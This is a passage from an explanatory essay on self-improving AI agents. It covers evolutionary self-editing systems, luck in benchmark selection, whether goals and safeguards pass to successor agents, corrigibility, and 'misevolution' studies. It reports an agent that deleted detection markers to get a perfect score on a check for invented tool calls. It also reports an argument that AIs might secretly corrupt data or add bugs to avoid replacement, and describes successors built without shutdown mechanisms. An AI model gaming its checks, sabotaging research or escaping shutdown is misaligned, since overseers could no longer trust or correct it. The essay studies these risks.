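- A successor on another machine is outside the fixed level unless somebody enforces the same rules there. Protecting the builder's own files doesn't prevent the builder from writing a new agent without those rules.
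- An agent may be able to influence the people who can edit the fixed level. Demski and colleagues name manipulation of people alongside direct self-modification as a way in which safeguards can disappear.
- Fixing the training procedure doesn't fix what it produces. Training may result in a model that plans, and has preferences about its own modification, without anyone having intended this.
- The developers have to get the fixed level right at the start, or keep for themselves the ability to change it.

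Demski and colleagues would study tiling even where developers believe they have ruled out self-modification, in case the developers are wrong. This makes sense because a fixed level restricts what an agent can do without changing what it wants. A failure in the barrier protecting a safeguard is much less serious if the agent has no wish to remove the safeguard than if it would do so given the chance.

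*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* also relies on restriction, specifying and constraining the system's architecture so that the intractable proof problems don't arise. The system never has to prove that a rewrite is optimal, because it learns from experience which parts perform best and discards the rest. But it can't identify a bad rewrite before running it, which was the appeal of proof. This matters little if the rewrite makes an agent slightly slower, but a rewrite that disables a safeguard may do damage before the system discards it.

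## Testing successors instead of proving them trustworthy

A builder that can't prove anything useful about its successor can still test it. The builder makes a changed copy of itself, gives the copy tasks with known answers, and keeps the change if the copy does well. Software companies decide whether to accept new versions in roughly the same way.

Two earlier systems took this approach with language models. STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer of Eric Zelikman and colleagues, had one agent write others and updated that agent based on how well the others performed. SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent of Maxime Robeyns, Martin Szummer and Laurence Aitchison, removed the division between the agent that writes and the agents it writes. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), SICA tests its agents on benchmarks and has the best one write the next version of their shared code.

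### The Darwin Gödel Machine

To build the best-known system of this kind, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with a single coding agent on a frozen model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024. It had one tool for running commands and another for viewing files or overwriting them whole. Over 80 rounds, the system produced 80 new agents in the following way:

1. **Archive.** The system keeps every working agent so far, along with its score. At the start there is only one.
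2. **Choice of parent.** It picks an agent at random, favoring those with high scores and few children.
3. **Diagnosis.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, worded like a request that a user might file with a software project.
4. **Self-edit.** The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
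5. **Evaluation.** The child attempts 10 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, whose bug reports people have checked for solvability. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. If it then solves more than 40% and ranks among the top two, it attempts a further 140.
6. **Return to the archive.** The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, however poor its score. The system discards the others.

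A low score therefore doesn't eliminate an agent. It only makes the agent less likely to become a parent. If α is an agent's score and n is the number of its working children, its weight in the draw is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent with no children has a weight of 0.5 if it scores 50% and 0.047 if it scores 20%, so the system is about ten times more likely to pick the stronger agent. Once the stronger agent has ten working children, its weight falls to 0.045, and the system becomes slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent if that one still has none.

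The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench. In a separate run on Polyglot, whose tasks cover several programming languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A human engineer might have made most of the changes. One early descendant replaced the tool that overwrote whole files with one that swaps an exact piece of text for another and makes no change if the text occurs more than once. Many later agents built on it. Others began to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. On SWE-bench, the best agent's ancestors include two that scored worse than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

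Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions with parts missing. The Polyglot scores here come from the 50 tasks used during the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: the newest working agent edits itself | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The best-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

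The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad edit handicaps every later agent. The Polyglot score in that version ended where it started. The last row shows a version that imitates SICA's way of choosing a parent.

The full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the first two controls cost about $10,000 each. They all had the same number of rounds, but nobody knows how much of the performance gap would have closed if another $12,000 had been spent on each control. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350.

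### Better programmers or better builders?

This evidence shows that the later agents are better at fixing bugs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues make the stronger claim that these agents are also better at improving agents, because editing an agent's scaffold overlaps with coding. If the overlap is large enough, each generation could speed up the next.

To test this claim, one has to separate a builder's skill from the quality of what it starts with. A mediocre builder that inherits an excellent agent may produce an excellent child by changing almost nothing. So every builder should start from the same agent a₀ and have the same number of attempts, k. Its building skill is then

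G(b) = (expected score of the best agent that b makes from a₀ in k attempts) − (score of a₀)

A good test of the claim that G rises along a lineage would use new tasks for the final scores, keep the underlying model the same, and repeat the whole procedure several times, because a single search can do well by chance.

The control in which the original agent does all the editing comes fairly close to measuring G. The full system, whose builders change, reached 50% on SWE-bench, while the control reached 39%. In the full system, 41 of the 80 new agents could still edit code, compared with 26 of 80 in the control. But the two searches soon worked on different agents, so the comparison doesn't measure G itself. The SWE-bench comparison also rests on single runs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues repeated the full system three times on Polyglot, where it averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3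 points, but they report no repeats of the controls.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that the agents that score best at coding are often not the best at building other agents. In the two earlier systems, the scores that guided the search correlated only weakly with how well an agent's descendants eventually did, at between 0.27 and 0.44 depending on the system and the benchmark.

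The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges an agent by its *clade*, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. The quantity of interest is the expected score of the best agent in the clade when the search ends. Nobody can know this in advance, so the system pools the test results so far:

estimate = passes in the clade / (passes in the clade + failures in the clade)

Suppose agent A has passed 6 of 10 tasks and its children have passed 10 of 40. Agent B has passed 4 of 10, but its children have passed 24 of 40. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favor A, unless B had far fewer children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine favors B, because B's clade (B and its descendants) has passed 28 of 50 tasks (56%) and A's has passed 16 of 50 (32%). It also adds some randomness, so that a clade with few results still gets a chance.

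The pooled estimate correlated much better with long-run success, at 0.78 and 0.63 on the two benchmarks. Some of that is expected, since the estimate already includes descendants' results. The estimate is also an average, whereas the quantity it estimates depends on the best descendant. Wang, Piękos and colleagues reduce this mismatch by testing promising agents more, which gives them more weight in the average.

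The Huxley version also saves processor time by deciding after every test whether to run another or make a new agent, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each child on a whole batch of tasks as soon as it exists. The Huxley version can therefore stop testing a child that fails its first nine tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, its best agent reached 56.67% with 2.38 times fewer processor hours, while the two earlier systems reached 53.33% and 50%. (SICA ran into repeated errors after using 45% of its budget.) If the test had 60 tasks, as those fractions suggest, the three scores are 34, 32 and 30 tasks, so the saving in processor time is more impressive than the lead. An agent produced in a run with GPT-5 mini, then tested with GPT-5 as its model, also matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on another version of the benchmark.

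Wang, Piękos and colleagues prove that anyone who knew the true value of every clade could reproduce the decisions of a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and don't affect each other, that proofs use no resources, and that every self-edit uses the same amount. These assumptions are tolerable for a benchmark, which a programmer can reset, but they fail for an agent at work. If the agent deletes a customer database, nobody can reset the situation to test the next version on it. The actual system also only estimates each clade's value, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any of its choices.

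### Editing the editing procedure

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the instructions for the diagnosis step, and no agent could change them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*. A *hyperagent* is a single program in which one part does the task and another part edits the whole program, including itself. The tests and the method for choosing parents stayed fixed in the main experiments.

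This matters most outside coding, where being good at the task may not make an agent much better at building agents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues therefore also tested agents on predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper and on writing reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated robot's behavior while it learns to move.

| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
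| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, original editor throughout | 0.0 | 0.213 |

These are medians of five runs on new tasks. The hyperagents did about as well as a system that people had adapted to each task, and the difference was not statistically significant. The starting agent's zero on papers makes the improvement look larger than it was, because that agent failed to answer in the required format. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that part of the rise to 0.710 came from learning to print the decision properly.

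They also measured building skill almost exactly as G defines it. They took builders from the finished runs, stopped them from editing themselves, and gave each 50 attempts to improve an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, a task the builders had never worked on. The original builder's median gain was zero, and builders from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine achieved little or nothing. Builders from the hyperagent runs achieved substantial gains. A further test showed that nearly all of the benefit came from the part that edits, not the part that does tasks. During the runs, the hyperagents had given themselves a persistent memory and a record of how earlier versions performed, both of which are useful for any task.

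In a direct test, one system has produced better builders. The result doesn't refute the original claim about coding, because the Darwin Gödel Machine's builders in this test had trained on papers and robots rather than coding. The size of the gain is also hard to interpret, because the starting agent for mathematics scored zero for formatting reasons. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they haven't shown accelerating improvement. That would require G to rise by more each generation, over many generations.

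The Mendel Gödel Machine of August 2026 changes the evidence an agent sees before it edits itself. Earlier systems generally showed the agent one failed attempt at one task. Liu and colleagues add two kinds of comparison. An agent may see its own attempts at two different tasks, which can reveal a recurring weakness. Or it may see how an agent from another lineage handled the same task, and adapt what worked to its own code. The system doesn't paste code from one agent into another. It steers agents toward tasks that others have already failed, so that there are attempts to compare.

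Liu and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. An agent has L components, d of them faulty, and each task needs k components to work. The chance of solving a task is then

P = ((L − d)/L)^k

With 100 components, 20 faults and 4 components per task, P is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Suppose each task instead uses 10 components, and an agent fails two tasks that have 3 components in common. If one fault caused both failures, it must be among those 3, so a random guess finds it with probability 1/3 instead of 1/10. But if the failures had separate causes, the agent will focus on 3 components that may all be fine. The proof that comparisons help assumes that the evidence doesn't mislead the agent in this way. In practice the system seems to work well, since the agent that reached 93.3% on Polyglot started at 50.8%.

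### When the best score is partly luck

Most of these systems report one of the best of many agents, so luck inflates the score even if every individual test is fair.

Suppose a system produces 100 variants, none of them any better than the rest. Each truly solves 50% of tasks, and each faces 60 of them. A typical variant solves about 30, and the standard deviation of the score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) = 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points

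The highest of 100 such scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, or 50 + 2.5 × 6.5 ≈ 66%. The system would report a gain of 16 points although no variant had improved. With 200 tasks, the best score by luck would be about 59%, and with 500 tasks about 56%. These estimates are for attempts that are independent coin tosses. If the variants all pass the same easy tasks and fail the same hard ones, chance raises the best score less.

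Luck can't explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's main result, a best score of 50% on SWE-bench. If all 41 working agents in that run had a true success rate of 20%, the best score on 60 tasks would have been about 32%. The comparisons between versions of the system are less certain. On Polyglot, the full system solved 19 tasks, only five more than the version with a fixed editor.

The solution is to retest the winner on tasks that played no part in choosing it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent, which was not picked for its score, scored 14.0% and 14.2%, so most of the gain remained on the full benchmark. The best agent's drop is what one would expect if it won partly by luck, though it may also have adapted to the 50 tasks.

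Testing on another benchmark or with another model is a harder test, and the results vary. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its model, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. But when Zhang, Hu and colleagues moved the Polyglot agent from o3-mini to the two Claude models, its advantage over the starting agent shrank to 1.3 and 1.2 percentage points. That is about three of the benchmark's 225 tasks, which is compatible with no advantage, though they count it as evidence that the improvements generalize.

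The Huxley-Gödel Machine has a partial remedy. It works out a range of plausible true scores for each agent, then makes its final choice by comparing a chosen percentile of those ranges instead of the raw scores. At the 5th percentile, for example, an agent that has passed 3 of 3 tasks gets about 47%, and one that has passed 45 of 60 gets about 65%. This stops an agent from winning on a short lucky streak, but someone still has to retest the winner to find out how good it is.

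### A perfect score without a repair

Testing agents on more tasks, and on new ones, reduces the influence of luck, but it doesn't help if the agent changes what the test measures. Zhang, Hu and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to use the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in its own agents.

Claude sometimes invented its tool calls. Instead of running the tests on its code, it wrote a plausible but fake log in which they had all passed. Sakana AI, which built the system with Jeff Clune's laboratory, adds in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the fake log then became part of the prompt, so the agent treated its changes as tested.

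To detect this, the researchers had the agent's control code insert markers in the log whenever a tool really ran. A model that was making up a tool call would tend to copy the markers into its own text, so a separate function searched that text for them. An agent could score up to 2.0 for inventing nothing and using its tools properly. The researchers hid the detection function from the agents because agents had exploited it more often when they could see it.

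In a run of 150 rounds, one lineage made real progress. Its agents improved the records of tool use and tried removing invented tool calls from the text, and one of them scored 1.67. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits by deleting the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. With no markers in the log, the model had none to copy, so the function detected no invented tool calls, whether or not the model still made them.

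This may not have involved any intention to deceive. The comments in the edited code describe the change as a move from text markers to a "structured format", which is ordinary tidying. A hurried reviewer might well have approved it. The search could not distinguish the two agents' methods and would have favored the agent that cheated because it had the higher score. The researchers noticed only because they kept every version of the code and read the changes.

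The agents couldn't reach the detection function, but they could edit the file containing the markers it relied on. So everything the score depends on, including the logs, has to be outside the agents' control, and hiding or locking the scorer alone isn't enough.

The main experiments had a similar possible weakness. The diagnosing model had access to the benchmark's private tests when it proposed an improvement, so it could have suggested changes that amounted to storing the answers. Zhang, Hu and colleagues read the logs and edits and found no sign of this, and the success on other benchmarks supports their conclusion.

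### What testing can guarantee

Learning theory gives precise conditions under which a score on known examples is evidence about performance on new ones. Its central idea is *capacity*, which measures how many different patterns a family of predictors can fit. The standard measure for yes-or-no predictions is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of examples for which the family can produce every possible combination of answers. Straight lines in a plane can split three points that aren't all in a row into two groups in every possible way, but they can't do this for any set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3. A family with very high capacity can fit almost anything, including noise, so a good fit is weak evidence that a predictor will do well on new examples.

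The usual guarantees assume that the family stays the same. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, asked what happens when an agent can rewrite its own way of learning and so change the family. Their answer is that a guarantee which holds for every possible distribution of examples survives if and only if there is a finite limit on the capacity of all the families that the agent could reach through its own edits. The proof has two halves:

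- If there is a limit K, one can treat everything reachable as part of a single large family fixed in advance. The ordinary theorem then covers all of its members at once, however many edits the agent makes.
- If there is no limit, then for any number of examples the agent can reach a family so rich that this number is too small for it. No amount of data is then enough in general.

They turn the first half into a rule with two gates. Let n be the number of test examples, let δ be the accepted chance of a misleading test, and let ε be the largest error in the measured scores that the theory allows for. Up to a constant factor,

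ε ≈ √((K + log(1/δ)) / n)

The agent may adopt an edit only if the new version stays within the limit K and its measured error is lower by at least 2ε + τ. The two measurements may each be off by up to ε in opposite directions, so a drop of that size means a true improvement of at least τ. The agent can keep reusing the same test examples, as long as nobody adjusts the family or the thresholds after seeing the results. In simulations, agents that followed the rule made a few edits and stopped, while agents that kept adding capacity got worse on new data.

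The rule is hard to satisfy. With K = 10, δ = 0.05 and 60 examples, and leaving out the constant, ε is about 0.46, so an edit would have to improve the score by more than 90 points. None of the coding experiments comes close to a guarantee by this standard.

However, it isn't hard to limit a scaffold's capacity. If the weights are frozen and the code can't exceed 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits, there are only finitely many possible scaffolds, and their VC dimension can't be much more than 800,000. The theorem's condition then holds, but getting ε down to 0.05 would take about 320 million test tasks. The limit is useful only if it is small compared with the number of tests, and it won't be for a program that can rewrite itself freely.

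Such agents may still succeed on new tasks. The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every possible distribution, including contrived ones, and large neural networks often do well on new data even though their capacity is far too high for such guarantees. The theorem also assumes that the test examples come from the same source as the later ones. That assumption no longer holds when an agent moves from handling bug reports to managing a company's servers, whatever its capacity.

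### Improvement without scores

ELITE (Explore-then-Integrate), a November 2026 method from Ren, Rong and colleagues, improves agents without using test scores to guide the process. This avoids the work of testing and the risk of choosing a version that scored well by luck. In each generation, the agent reads its own code, proposes several separate improvements, and implements each one on its own copy of the same parent. Then the model reads the resulting programs, works out which changes complement, duplicate or contradict each other, and writes one new version that combines the compatible ones.

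Automatic checks test whether the new version runs, has the required interfaces, and changes only what it is allowed to change. If it fails, the parent stays in place. No candidate attempts a benchmark task until the process is over.

On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to the earlier one, ELITE's score rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3%, a difference of one task. ELITE was 8.8 times faster than the first and 3.2 times faster than the second. When Ren, Rong and colleagues removed the automatic checks, performance collapsed.

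If a model can get nearly the same improvement by reading code and using its judgment, the thousands of test runs in the evolutionary approach may contribute less than they seem to, at least with a recent model that has probably read a great deal about how to design coding agents. Test runs may matter more for improvements that nobody has written about, because the model has less relevant knowledge to base its judgment on.

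ELITE's final score is also easier to trust, because nobody chose the agent for its score. But during the process there is no evidence that any generation is better than the last, only the model's judgment that it should be. The same model proposes, writes and judges the changes, so it may approve its own mistakes.

### What a higher score says about safety

A gain on fresh tasks that is too large to be luck is good evidence that an agent has got better at tasks of that kind. It is almost no evidence about safety, because a coding benchmark doesn't measure safety. An agent that asks permission before deleting a file gets no answer during the benchmark, so a child without this habit may score higher. Whether lineages do lose safe behavior in this way is an empirical question. A higher score can even be a reason for more caution, since a more capable agent can do more damage.

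Zhang, Hu and colleagues largely accept this. They call benchmark gains necessary but insufficient, and warn that the loop could amplify bad behavior over generations if the benchmark doesn't capture what people want. They report no evidence of harmful behavior in the agents they produced, but they base this on monitoring the agents and reading their changes. Isolated environments, time limits and restricted network access also did much to keep the experiment safe, and would have helped whether or not the agents were trustworthy.

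One proposal is to add safety to the evaluation criteria. A test of safe behavior is better evidence of safety than a coding score, but it has the same statistical limits. If an agent behaves well in all 60 of its trials, testers can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves in less than about 5% of such situations. An agent that does something disastrous in one of every thousand tasks, on average, would pass all 60 trials 94% of the time.

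Selecting among many variants makes this worse. Suppose each of 100 variants misbehaves in 5% of trials. The chance that any particular one gets through 60 trials without a failure is 0.95⁶⁰, or under 5%, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does is about 99%. A search for a variant with a clean record will almost certainly find one, and that variant will be exactly as dangerous as the others. Only new trials that had no influence on the choice provide evidence that it is safer.

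## Whether goals and safeguards pass to the next agent

A successor's coding score is poor evidence of whether it has kept its builder's goal or the safeguards people gave the builder. An agent can pass on one without the other. Suppose an agent's goal is to close support tickets, and its control code makes it ask a person before issuing a refund. Its successor may inherit the goal but not the rule, or may keep the rule while pursuing a slightly different goal. Theorists have mostly asked what kind of successor a capable agent would choose to build, but in experiments since 2025, agents have lost safe behavior that nobody decided to remove.

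### Why an agent would build successors that share its goals

Stephen Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argued that almost any agent has a reason to preserve its goals, whatever they are. This makes goal preservation an *instrumental* aim, which an agent adopts because it helps with something else. For an agent that can build successors, the argument goes as follows:

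1. The agent has stable goals and judges its options by them.
2. It recognizes that a successor with the same goals would serve them better than a successor with different ones.
3. It is able to build a successor with the same goals.
4. So, other things being equal, any successor it builds will share its goals.

Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books and an arsonist who alters it to enjoy burning them. An agent that foresaw this would judge the change by its present goal and find a future of burning books terrible, even though it would be satisfied with the new goal once altered. In the same way, the ticket-closing agent would reject a successor that preferred writing documentation, however good the documentation might be.

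An agent may not try to pass its goals to its successor. A language-model agent may pursue one goal under one prompt and another under the next, so it may have no stable goal to preserve. It may also never consider what its successor's goals will be. Bostrom argued that agents will tend to preserve their goals, but he allowed exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals because others will then trust it enough to cooperate.

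Even if every premise holds, the argument applies only to goals, not to safeguards. If an agent's goal is to close tickets, a rule that it must ask a person about each refund slows it down. Unless the agent values the rule for its own sake, the same reasoning that favors copying the goal favors leaving out the rule. A lineage of agents could therefore lose its safeguards because each agent passes on the goal faithfully.

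### Salib's objection

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about AI risk, has an online supplement that draws the usual conclusion about self-improvement. According to *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most of them would have good reason not to. A more capable AI with different goals is dangerous to the people who build it, and he thinks it is dangerous to an AI builder for the same reasons. (He treats words like "want" and "fear" as metaphors. The argument only needs agents that act as if they had goals.)

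Salib attacks the third premise. He takes an AI that makes paper clips and considers several ways in which it might try to give a better successor the same goal:

- **Copy the objective function**, the formula that scores an agent's behavior during training. If the formula credits the builder only for paper clips that the builder makes, the copy will credit the successor only for its own. The two then compete for metal, and the successor is better at competing.
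- **Share one objective function**, so that the two agents' scores can't diverge. The builder can also do this by retraining itself. But training rewards behavior without settling what the trained agent ends up pursuing. A builder that got its rewards for bending wire may have come to value bending. Its successor may discover that casting is faster and come to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but by the builder's standard it is a failure.
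- **Make exact copies.** This involves no new training, so the copies have the builder's goals. But if the goal is "maximize the metal that I bend", every copy is a rival. Salib expects such goals to be common, because training usually rewards an agent for what it does itself.

The trouble with casting and bending is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent learns to pursue something that coincided with reward in training. Salib cites an experiment with a program that collected keys and used them to open chests. It was rewarded only for opening chests, and its training environments always had more chests than keys. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it gathered all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. A builder can't avoid the problem by copying its actual goal instead of its objective function, because nobody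 can read that goal from the weights.

An agent's response to this danger depends on which abilities it acquires first. If it can recognize the danger before it can improve itself, and can improve itself before it can align a successor, it will hold off on improving itself until it has solved alignment. Salib considers this order the most likely, since most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. He predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs can influence it.

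The difficulty of alignment isn't enough to establish this, because an agent might take the gamble. Let 1 be the value of carrying on unchanged, judged by the builder's own goal. Let g be the value of building a successor that shares the goal, m the value of building one that doesn't, and a the probability that the successor shares it. Building is better on average when

ag + (1 − a)m > 1, that is, when a > (1 − m)/(g − m).

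If a misaligned successor is worth nothing (m = 0) and an aligned one is worth twice as much as carrying on (g = 2), the builder needs a more than 50% chance that the successor will be aligned. If an aligned one is worth a hundred times as much, the builder needs just over 1%. Salib could reply that a hostile successor is worse than nothing. With m = −10 and g = 2, the builder needs about 92%. He could also reply that waiting for a solution to alignment is better than either option.

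But the agent may not be able to wait. Salib notes that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. An agent that expects people to replace it with a model that doesn't share its goals has little to lose by building its own successor. Salib instead concludes that such agents might secretly obstruct AI research, by corrupting data or adding bugs, to stop people from building something worse.

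There is also a selection effect, because if nine agents in ten decline to build successors, every lineage starts with the tenth. Present agents build because people tell them to. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, for example, edited their own code because the system assigned them that task. Salib excludes systems with no model of their own goals from his argument, and says that using them to improve AI is a serious danger that needs close scrutiny. His argument may be right about agents that weigh their own interests, but it gives little reassurance about lineages that developers run deliberately.

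### Does keeping the same weights solve the problem?

Most of Salib's examples involve new training or exact copying. The exception is an AI that only improves its hardware to run faster. Salib considers this relatively low-risk, but thinks that a large change in speed alone could give the AI goals that conflict with its present ones. A coding agent that rewrites its scaffold does none of these things, since it changes the scaffold from Σ to Σ′ and keeps the same weights θ. Without new training, a goal has no new chance to misgeneralize, and every disposition in the weights carries over. This would be a good answer to Salib if the agent's goal were entirely in θ and did not refer to the agent itself.

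However, the dispositions in θ can depend heavily on the text in Σ. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model in a way that gave it a preference for wolves. During training, its standing instructions identified it as ChatGPT. With those instructions in place, 97.9% of its answers to questions about animals mentioned wolves. When the instructions identified it as Qwen, the figure was 0.9%, even though the weights were the same. The study measured a preference for an animal, not a goal, but it shows how much a builder can change an agent's behavior by editing one sentence of the scaffold.

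An agent's memory, which it writes as it works, raises the same problem. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, points out that a useful memory system has to store beliefs and skills, such as which folder a report belongs in. The same system could store the belief that AI agents are a type of person, or a technique for hiding what the agent does. It is hard to block entries like these while keeping the useful ones. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) adds that an unsafe lesson can outlast the experience behind it once the agent has turned the lesson into a saved skill or tool. A successor that inherits the tool gets the lesson without any record of where it came from.

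Keeping the weights therefore deals with misgeneralization in new training, but not with goals that depend on the prompt or on memory.

### Successors that accept being switched off

An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down and doesn't deceive them. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues, introduced the term to AI safety and included the requirement that any new agents a corrigible agent creates must also be corrigible. Without this requirement, people could shut down an agent and find that the agents it had created were still running.

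The usual reasoning about goals works against corrigibility, because an agent that people have switched off closes no tickets. One proposed remedy, which the 2015 paper examines, is to make the agent *indifferent* to the button. Let U_N be the value of its normal work and U_S a measure of how well it shuts down. The agent's utility is then

U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press], if somebody does

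The last two terms compensate the agent so that, on average, it does exactly as well if the button is pressed as if it is left alone. The agent therefore gains nothing by guarding the button or pressing it, and once somebody presses it, the agent does best by shutting down.

Suppose this agent builds a successor. With a working shutdown mechanism, the successor is slightly slower and closes 99 tickets. Without one, it closes 100. If nobody presses the button, leaving the mechanism out is better. If somebody presses it, a successor without the mechanism keeps running, which may be disastrous according to U_S, but the compensation rises by exactly as much as the expected value of U_S falls. The options are still worth 99 and 100, so the agent leaves the mechanism out. After the press, the agent may try to stop the successor, because U_S is then all it can still affect, but by then it may be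 unable to.

Compensating an agent for being shut down removes its reason to resist shutdown, but also any reason to care whether its successors can be shut down. If a successor's shutdown mechanism doesn't hinder the agent's goals, the agent has no reason to either keep or remove it, and might delete it while tidying the code.

A corrigible builder needs a positive preference for successors that accept shutdown and that build only successors of the same kind. Without the second requirement, its successors could build agents that resist shutdown. A builder that acts only on proof then faces the Löbian obstacle when it tries to prove that its successor will follow the rule. The rule also depends on what counts as an agent. If it covers every program that runs unattended, it makes it hard for the builder to write even a backup script, but if it covers only programs that call a language model,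 it misses a simple script that restarts the builder after shutdown.

### Losing safeguards by accident

None of this theory is needed for a safeguard to disappear. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the word *misevolution* for cases in which an agent's changes to itself have harmful results that nobody intended. They tested changes to memory, workflow, weights and tools. Some of the clearest results come from a benchmark of requests for harmful code, such as malware:

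| What changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | After a corrective instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Produced harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Produced harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

In the memory experiment, an agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing ordinary bugs and summarized the strategies that worked. With those summaries in its prompt, it refused far fewer harmful requests, even though its weights hadn't changed. Instructing it to treat memories as references and make its own decision reversed only part of the drop in refusals.

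In the workflow experiment, a program searched for a better way to organize calls to one model on harmless coding problems. It settled on making three attempts and then combining or choosing among them. On harmful requests, the last step tended to choose the most detailed attempt. In one case it chose working communication with an attacker's server over a mock-up that only printed messages. Refusals fell even though the underlying model was no more likely to help with malware on any one attempt. If one attempt ends in refusal 36.3% of the time and the attempts are independent, all three do so 0.363³, or 4.8%, of the time. A selector that always passed over refusals would leave about 5%, close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. Real attempts at the same request are probably not independent, so the match may be partly luck.

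Changes to the weights had similar effects. Shao and colleagues tested models from Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. Every model became less safe, even when its training data contained nothing openly harmful. Safety declined gradually in runs of 200 training steps, with a safety test every ten steps. Additional safety training raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Another system, an agent that operates a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

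An agent with memory can lose its safeguards suddenly. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent behaved stably until round 60 and then collapsed. The logs show that shortly before the collapse, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. The cause of the collapse is fairly clear, but its size is uncertain because each safety test had only ten questions.

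Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 histories by hand, in which a questionable habit had earned good ratings, and gave them to seven leading models. On average, the models made unsafe choices in 71.8% of cases, compared with none when they had no memory. One medical assistant advised a person who had been shot to take deep breaths. Because the researchers chose the histories, the results show that memory can mislead an agent, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

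The tool experiments measure how often agents build or accept something dangerous, not whether they have become less safe than before. Across eight models and 25 pairs of tasks, agents that wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one acted unsafely 65.5% of the time. In roughly half of these cases the tool was flawed, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. One agent wrote a tool that removed names and telephone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. Agents were also poor at spotting malicious code in software from the internet. The best of six models refused 7.28% of 371 infected projects, and 69.0% when the prompt asked it to check whether each project was safe.

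All these agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and most went through a single process of change rather than a long lineage. Later work on repeated self-modification suggests how such losses could escape notice. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models kept the key words of their stated values through many edits. A line such as "be honest and careful" is easy to copy, so its presence in a later version is weak evidence of how that version behaves. The models also adopted changes that they rated as improvements but that had no detectable benefit. Each model relied on a single test conversation and did not account for the possibility that the result was due to chance. Claude stopped modifying itself at once, while GPT-4o kept elaborating for 101 rounds.

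### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A builder that trains its successor on its own output can pass on traits that never appear in that output. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. As Nief and colleagues describe it, the basic experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers instruct a *teacher* model to love an animal, such as cats.
2. The teacher continues random sequences of numbers. A filter removes every answer that contains anything besides numbers.
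3. The researchers train a *student*, a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining numbers.
4. They ask the student about its favorite animal.

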